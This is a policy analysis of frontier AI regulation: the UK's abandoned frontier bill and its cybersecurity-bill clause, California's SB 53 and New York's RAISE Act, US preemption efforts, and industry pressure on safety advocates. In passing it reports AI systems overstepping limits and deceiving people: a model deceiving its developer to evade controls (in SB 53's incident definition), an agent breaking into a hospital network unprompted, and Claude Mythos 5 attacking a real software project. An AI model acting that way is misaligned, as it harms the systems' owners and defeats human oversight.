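The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning, Labour took up the promise in the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the new government's planned laws. Ministers said they would turn the developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties and define UK AISI's role in an Act of Parliament. They delayed the bill several times in 2025. In a television appearance on 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of such a law.

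### From delay to abandonment

A government delays a law if it still intends to pass it but moves the date. It dilutes the law if it passes something weaker, and abandons it if it no longer intends to pass it at all. British ministers have now done some of each:

| Date | Position | Best description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | The new government plans binding rules | Promise |
| 2025 | Ministers put the bill off several times | Delay |
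| June 2026 | A cybersecurity bill is under way, and peers are still asking about AI safety | Delay |
| October 2026 | Ministers propose an AI clause for the cybersecurity bill | Dilution |
| December 2026 | Reynolds rejects a frontier AI law and compulsory testing | Abandonment, at least for now |

By early 2025 the government's priorities had shifted, but it had not renounced the bill. On 29 January Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about a "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth", which he presented as building on the government's safety work. He enclosed the final International AI Safety Report.

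By the summer of 2026 the delay still had no clear end. On 4 June a member of the House of Lords complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", and asked the minister when it would act, according to the debate record republished by Parallel Parliament (2026).

The government changed its account that autumn, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He was more open to the idea in a speech on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But his written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), contains no separate bill on frontier models. It extends a scheme that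 had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software, announces plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and raises the possibility of changing the cybersecurity bill.

In the speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared UK AISI to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 with four inspectors. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports his point that expertise matters as much as legislation. Unlike the factory inspectors, however, the more than 100 people who now inspect frontier models for Britain have no law to enforce.

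Reynolds was blunter in December, when he told the BBC that no single country could pass a law of this kind, and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). It is no longer accurate to call the bill delayed, because Reynolds objected to the law itself rather than its timing, and cabinet ministers normally speak for the whole government, although he is not the minister for AI. A later government could still revive the bill.

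### The clause in the cybersecurity bill

The closest thing Britain has to a frontier AI law is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy, health care and drinking water. The government proposed the amendment on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After consulting industry, ministers would set the details through secondary legislation (regulations made under an existing Act).

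In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly. On Smith's reading, if an electricity company relied on an American model, the government could treat the model's developer, wherever it is based, as a critical supplier to an essential service. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test its own models, and impose sanctions if it refused.

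Even on this reading, the clause is much weaker than what Labour promised. The promised law would have covered developers because their models were powerful, whereas the clause would cover them only if a British essential service depended on them, which is closer to the regulation by use that Newsom recommended when he vetoed SB 1047. It could cover a small model that helps run a power station but would not cover a far more capable one that no essential service used. It would also be hard to use to test a model before release, because a developer would probably not count as a critical supplier until a service was using its model.

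The clause has one advantage over a narrow security law. Narayan said in a statement that the government wants the bill to deal with "loss of control risks" as well as cyberattacks, and to help identify near misses. A hospital could therefore have to report an AI agent that broke into its network without anyone telling it to.

Smith complains that the government introduced such a wide power at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it. The objection is fair, particularly as so much would depend on regulations that nobody has seen. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

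### What Britain can require without a new law

According to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), Reynolds's alternative to a frontier law is Britain's existing system, in which each regulator oversees AI in its own sector. For instance, the financial regulator can question a bank about a model it uses to decide who gets a loan. The regulator has much less power over the American company that trained the model, which is the usual limitation of regulating AI by its uses.

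Some MPs think the system is weak even in the areas it is meant to cover. In a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that regulators can audit a service when people provide it but have no equivalent means of enforcement when an AI tool does. He wanted Parliament to extend the scope of the rules and the ways of enforcing them.

Copyright law applies to developers directly. At the party conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and partly because copyright made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer in Britain may train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed. If it uses other people's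 work without permission, the owners can sue, but the state is unlikely to prosecute.

A larger problem with Narayan's argument is that developers can train their models elsewhere and sell them in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images faced this problem when it sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, for copying its pictures. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain, and it dropped that part of the case. Copyright may discourage a company from building a frontier model in Britain, but it does not make models built abroad safer for British users.

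British law has had more success against particular harmful outputs. Narayan told his October audience that he had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He also said that the government had stood up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and that its position had been upheld. The case suggests that Britain can change how a foreign developer behaves, at least when the harm is obvious and the remedy is easy, since blocking one kind of picture is a much smaller burden on a developer than handing over an unreleased model.

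No existing power does what the frontier bill was meant to do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, finds that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The state cannot compel a developer to let it test a model or to report serious incidents, and it cannot stop a release. The committee praises UK AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing if a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe, which is when the government would most need legal powers.

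### Pressure from Parliament

MPs were worried about voluntary access to AI models before Labour took office. In May 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, according to Wired-Gov. The proposal was mild because it relied on embarrassment and needed no new law. Yet the Financial Times, not the government, brought Anthropic's failure to share Mythos 5.1 to public attention.

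The demands have since become much stronger. ControlAI, an advocacy group, has lobbied members of parliament for binding rules. In September 2026 peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Kelly (2026) reported the call in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, along with the objection that Britain would still depend on foreign technology. Most frontier models run on computers outside Britain, where a British off switch would not work.

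The business committee's report is the most detailed of these demands and the hardest for ministers to dismiss, because seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party and the committee scrutinises Reynolds's department. The report lists ten gaps in the law, including the lack of agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, weak controls on how companies use models internally before release, and poor protection for whistleblowers. Its proposed remedies include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the "reasonable care" that SB 1047 would have required. It also recommends that Britain pursue an international convention on AI safety in 2027, when it will hold the G20 presidency.

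Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law 18 days after the committee reported. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had also just called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds did not strictly contradict Metreweli, because a norm need not be a law. But such testing was already the usual practice in Britain, and Anthropic had departed from it without penalty.

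### Ministers' reasons and the evidence for them

People have attributed the missing bill to the government's growth policy, the copyright dispute, changes of minister and a wish to stay close to Washington. Ministers' enthusiasm for growth probably helps explain the delays of 2025. Kyle's letter fits this explanation, and the peer who spoke in June 2026 thought the government still feared holding back growth and saw Europe as a warning. The business committee argues that regulation could help growth, because people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and Britain could earn money by selling its expertise in testing. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

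The evidence that copyright delayed the safety rules is weaker. The two issues can be handled separately, since a law could require developers to report dangerous incidents without settling whether they owe novelists money. Narayan has instead used copyright to argue that Britain hardly needs a bill, but the Getty case makes that argument unconvincing.

Burnham gave the AI minister a seat in the cabinet and set up an AI taskforce that reports directly to him, so he has the means to revive the promised bill. Changes of minister can slow a bill down, and responsibility for AI has also moved between departments, but this turnover cannot explain why he has not revived it.

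Dependence on the United States is the best-supported explanation for the government's position in late 2026, because Reynolds gave it himself. He told the BBC the danger was that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it took a legal step. He added that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. According to Constantin, the Guardian also reported that officials feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The evidence for 2025 is more circumstantial, mainly that Britain and the United States both stayed out of the Paris declaration.

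The fear of losing access is reasonable, since Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. Narayan said in October that his officials had spent weeks working with developers and Washington to "retain access" for the institute. They had some success, since the institute was by then testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. However, Britain had no frontier law during either the June cutoff or the Mythos 5.1 episode, so avoiding regulation had not secured the access that Reynolds wanted to protect.

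Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. Because the EU regulates frontier developers and Britain does not, the comparison gives a rough idea of how a frontier law affects releases. The difference is four releases in every hundred, and other European laws may account for some of it, so the effect looks modest. The risk may be greater for Britain, though, because its market is much smaller than the EU's and a developer would lose less by leaving it.

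Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is legally right, and the EU already sets such terms for its own market. But Parliament cannot make an American company hand over an unreleased model if the US government forbids it. Given contradictory orders, the company would obey the US government and perhaps stop selling in Britain.

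Reynolds's objection is therefore strongest against compulsory testing before release and much weaker against the committee's other proposals. Developers can report serious incidents and publish their safety plans without giving their models to a foreign government, and Parliament could protect whistleblowers at British offices without the US government's help. American developers also could not easily threaten to leave Britain over a duty to publish a safety framework, because California's SB 53 already requires them to publish one.

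## State transparency laws and the attempt to override them

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law, also by Scott Wiener, keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. It mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop such laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

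### From the expert report to SB 53

SB 53 began 2025 as a small bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, both left over from SB 1047. Wiener expanded it in July, a month after the experts Newsom had appointed published their final report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light".

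The experts compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Developers know the most about what their models can do, so good policy depends on getting them to disclose it. The report also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to report them. Both ideas went into the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators.

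Legislators followed the experts less closely on other points. The report discussed independent evaluation, but SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The experts wanted a way to update or replace the law's thresholds as the technology changed. Under SB 53, a state department can recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

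The report probably affected the bill's politics more than its content, since SB 1047 would already have required published safety plans and incident reports. Newsom would have found it hard to reject these measures again after his own experts, led by a prominent opponent of SB 1047, recommended them.

### What the two laws require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most demanding requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if one is, and how it protects its models from theft. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each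 new model and regularly send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

The law sets no minimum standard for these frameworks, so a developer with lax thresholds complies as long as it describes them honestly and keeps to them. But the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it. This gives legal force to promises like the ones companies made at Seoul, but it leaves a large gap, because a developer can change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

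| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Release of unreasonably dangerous models | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
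| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Mainly safety staff | None of its own |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The states dropped the requirements that could have stopped a release or let an outsider check a developer's work, as well as SB 1047's customer checks at large computing clusters. They also made the penalties much smaller. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined.

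The revenue test also creates a gap, because a startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but it would not face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, a condition SB 1047 did not have, so a developer need not report a theft until someone has been hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in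 July 2026 would probably not have qualified, since it injured nobody and the people it deceived did not work for Anthropic.

The whistleblower rules protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations. An engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal therefore has less protection than a colleague on the team.

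New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December only after legislators agreed to change it. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews traces the changes to a clash between the technology industry and the bill's sponsors. The industry's super PAC later spent money to keep one of those sponsors, Alex Bores, out of Congress.

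Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026. The amended version replaced a test based on training costs with California's $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) had said it would. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the result closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. Nexairi Mentis lists the new penalties and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

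New York's most important addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules under the act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York could therefore make its requirements more detailed without passing another law, which California mostly cannot do.

### Compliance so far

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only SB 53 has had time to change what developers do. Its most visible effect has been the publication of documents such as Anthropic's compliance framework, released in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The leading companies already did much of this work voluntarily, but the law now keeps them from quietly stopping.

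In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as highly capable at hacking, and the group said the company had not applied the safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI said it had complied because it meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness of letting companies write the rules they must follow, because vague rules are harder to break. Still, SB 53 allowed the group to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law rather than only a promise.

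Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well incident reporting works. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary until 2027. That summary will be anonymised, so it will not show which companies had incidents.

### The ten-year moratorium

Congress nearly blocked both laws before they were signed. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

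The margin exaggerates how much senators liked state regulation, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear he had lost. But the opposition was real and much broader than the safety field. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had objected, along with child-safety campaigners and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. Most of them were defending laws on other subjects, but their efforts also helped SB 53.

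Republican leaders tried again that autumn, looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December, and Trump turned to an executive order days later.

### Order 14365

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute. Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, therefore tried to weaken state laws indirectly. Its text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies several ways to do so:

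- The Justice Department creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose access, as far as federal law allows, to broadband money left over after they have paid for new networks.
- Other agencies consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no such laws or promise not to enforce them.
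- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

The proposed disclosure standard is the most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are mainly disclosure laws. The FTC's argument barely applies to them, because neither law tells developers what their models may say. The order also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. The order included no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

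Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the task force cannot suspend a state law itself and has to persuade a court to do so. The firm also writes that the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force. The order, however, lets the task force choose its own targets.

The order's constitutional arguments vary in strength. One is that state AI laws unlawfully regulate business beyond the state's borders. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that sets standards for the treatment of pigs whose pork is sold in the state, even if they are raised elsewhere. The argument that compulsory disclosure can violate a company's right to free speech is probably a greater danger to SB 53. xAI has already made a related claim against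 another California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The trade-secrets objection is weaker against SB 53 because it lets developers redact their secrets.

### Pressure on Utah and Colorado

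The White House could also put pressure on states without going to court. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill, HB 286, to make frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in writing that it opposed the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill did not pass. It was a transparency measure from the president's own party, and Trump's order had promised to leave child protection to the states. The White House's opposition was therefore not limited to heavy regulation by Democratic states.

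Colorado's AI Act, the only state law that Order 14365 mentions, concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* sets out both claims. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuit may have helped bring about the replacement, but Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once.

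Other states were less cautious. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but he signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal pressure seems to have worked mainly where a governor or legislature already had doubts.

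### One national standard, or none

Congress has good reasons to regulate frontier models itself. Developers are unlikely to build different versions for different states, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, including for voters who had no say in it. If states disagree about what counts as an incident or how to test for a dangerous ability, developers spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on safety. The federal government also has classified knowledge of weapons and its own testing centre, whereas California's reports go to an office that mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

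Industry's figures are less convincing. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. But most of these don't concern frontier developers, and New York's amendments removed much of the conflict for those companies.

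The larger problem in 2025 was that nobody offered a national standard to replace the state laws. The moratorium would have removed state duties without creating federal ones, and Order 14365 called for a "minimally burdensome" standard that did not yet exist. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

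California had prepared for a federal standard. SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. The law also overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so California accepted the argument against a patchwork of rules within its own borders. If states wait for Congress, developers also have less reason to support a federal law, because they have no state laws to escape.

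A serious federal proposal came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four other sponsors, two from each party.

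The FRONTIER Act would restore some of what the states gave up. It provides for independent organisations to check developers' safety work and for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities if a catastrophe were imminent. In exchange, states could not impose new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to this restriction on states and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

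Trahan proposed a different bargain on 19 November, after Democrats had won the House. The federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. If Congress required incident reports within seven days (a hypothetical figure), New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. The bill as originally introduced would instead have barred states from setting new deadlines shorter than seven days.

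A floor would leave states free to set stricter rules but would not give industry the single rulebook it wants. It could also lead to lawsuits over which law is stricter, for instance if a state had a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. If both chambers do not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

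## Industry pressure on safety advocates and election spending

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. A company can capture regulation by keeping the rules weak or by making them so demanding that competitors struggle to comply. Sacks complained that Anthropic wanted demanding rules and that startups were suffering as a result.

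### The charge against Anthropic

In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) described "something fiendishly complex" inside AI systems that people can neither fully explain nor predict, and called this "inherently very scary". The day after Clark published the speech, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic's strategy was "based on fear-mongering" and that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

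Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, who co-wrote the AI Action Plan, extended the charge to the safety field. He wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" was angry about losing influence and was using one state to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, quotes him and also reports the main outside defence of Anthropic, from the investor Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" and said his firm owns part of it.

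Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the company's chief executive responded more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the revenue test that exempts smaller companies from SB 53's main duties, and that damaging startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He said he would have preferred a federal standard but had supported a state law because Congress was too slow.

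SB 53 does little to protect big companies from small ones, because its heaviest duties depend on revenue. Those duties applied to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year by Amodei's figures, and to hardly any startups. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to Anthropic's large competitors, although the advantage SB 53 gave Anthropic over them was small. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so the law cost it little, while a large rival with less careful safety practices would have had to spend more to catch up. Anthropic also sells itself as the careful developer, so it gains when the law makes everyone's safety practices visible. But OpenAI and Google had their own frameworks by then, and SB 53's fines are tiny for any of these companies.

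Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility for state regulation. The main ideas in SB 53 came from Newsom's experts as well, and on SB 1047 the company had mostly pushed for weaker enforcement. But Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53, which must have made the bill easier to sign.

The charge better fits Anthropic's support for export controls. In the same statement, Amodei argued against selling American chips to China, calling such sales the real risk to American leadership. Stricter controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors far more than SB 53 holds back any startup. The controls may still be good policy, and many people with nothing to gain support them. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to read the rule closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

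The same test applies to Sacks's side. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, included executives at Sacks's venture capital firm. Sacks had left his White House job by then, but the quarrel continued. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had again defended Anthropic's views at length on X, this time against an investor who had criticised them on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

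### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

While the White House was publicly criticising safety advocates, OpenAI was demanding private documents from them. On 10 October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Encode, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047 and worked on SB 53, had accused OpenAI of intimidation. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and one of its three full-time employees, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI while the legislature was still debating SB 53.

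The subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) arose from a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk was trying to stop the company from turning its nonprofit structure into a more conventional business. Encode was not a party to the case, but it had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the subpoena's nine requests himself, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed them in *More on OpenAI's Paranoid Lawfare Against Advocates of SB 53*, a post as hostile as its title. Most of the requests concerned possible links between Encode and Musk, or Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. Three went much further:

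- documents showing all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each gift
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI"

Calvin said the last request would have covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The bill protected whistleblowers, so some of the people who wrote to him may have had good reason to keep their names from the company.

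Kwon's explanation was that Musk was suing OpenAI for his own financial benefit, that Encode had quickly taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas routine and said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down. The deputy was working for the law firm's usual delivery service and had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

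That denial is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI asked for. According to Calvin, the company wrote to Newsom proposing to waive the bill's requirements for any developer that did evaluation work with the federal government. OpenAI did such work, so the change would have exempted it. Kwon described the company's comments as an attempt to harmonise the bill with other standards. Either way, OpenAI was trying to shape a law so that it would escape the requirements, which is closer to regulatory capture than anything Anthropic did on SB 53.

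Kwon's reasons would justify the questions about Musk but not the one about SB 53. They also do little to explain why other groups were subpoenaed. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Michael Page, a former litigator who had once worked at OpenAI, named three that had filed nothing in the Musk case. He wrote that the common factor among the subpoenaed groups he knew of was their campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of them on that campaign, but anyone can check whether a group filed a brief.

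One of the three was the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the group had no money from Musk and he would gladly have said so if asked, but OpenAI had in effect asked him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had "suddenly" appeared around the time of the lawsuit. Johnston answered that it was 19 months old, Futurism reported.

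None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. If so, Kwon could have apologised and withdrawn the request about SB 53, but he defended it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

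OpenAI got little from the requests. Encode objected to them and, Calvin said, never received an answer. Kwon confirmed that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the documents and refused to discuss others, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in August a magistrate judge had already blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more evidence about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it. Newsom still signed SB 53. In May 2026 a jury threw out Musk's lawsuit, the supposed reason for the requests, as Bennett (2026) reported for PBS.

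The subpoenas still burdened their recipients. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which saved it thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston said that after the news coverage, insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project. Such burdens are trivial for OpenAI but serious for a group with three employees, so a subpoena can discourage criticism even if the recipient hands over no documents.

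### Leading the Future and Public First

The technology industry spent far more on elections than on subpoenas. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, copied the methods of Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as gathering a huge sum, using some of it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and giving the rest to friendly candidates of both parties. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

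Public First started some months later to oppose it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit arm, on condition that none of it went to elections, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Anthropic's money for public education can still free other donors' money for campaigns. The nonprofit arm does not disclose its donors, but its head, Brad Carson, says they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

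Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investor Ron Conway | Anthropic, Amodei |
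| View of state AI laws | One national framework should override them | They should stand until Congress passes a comprehensive law |
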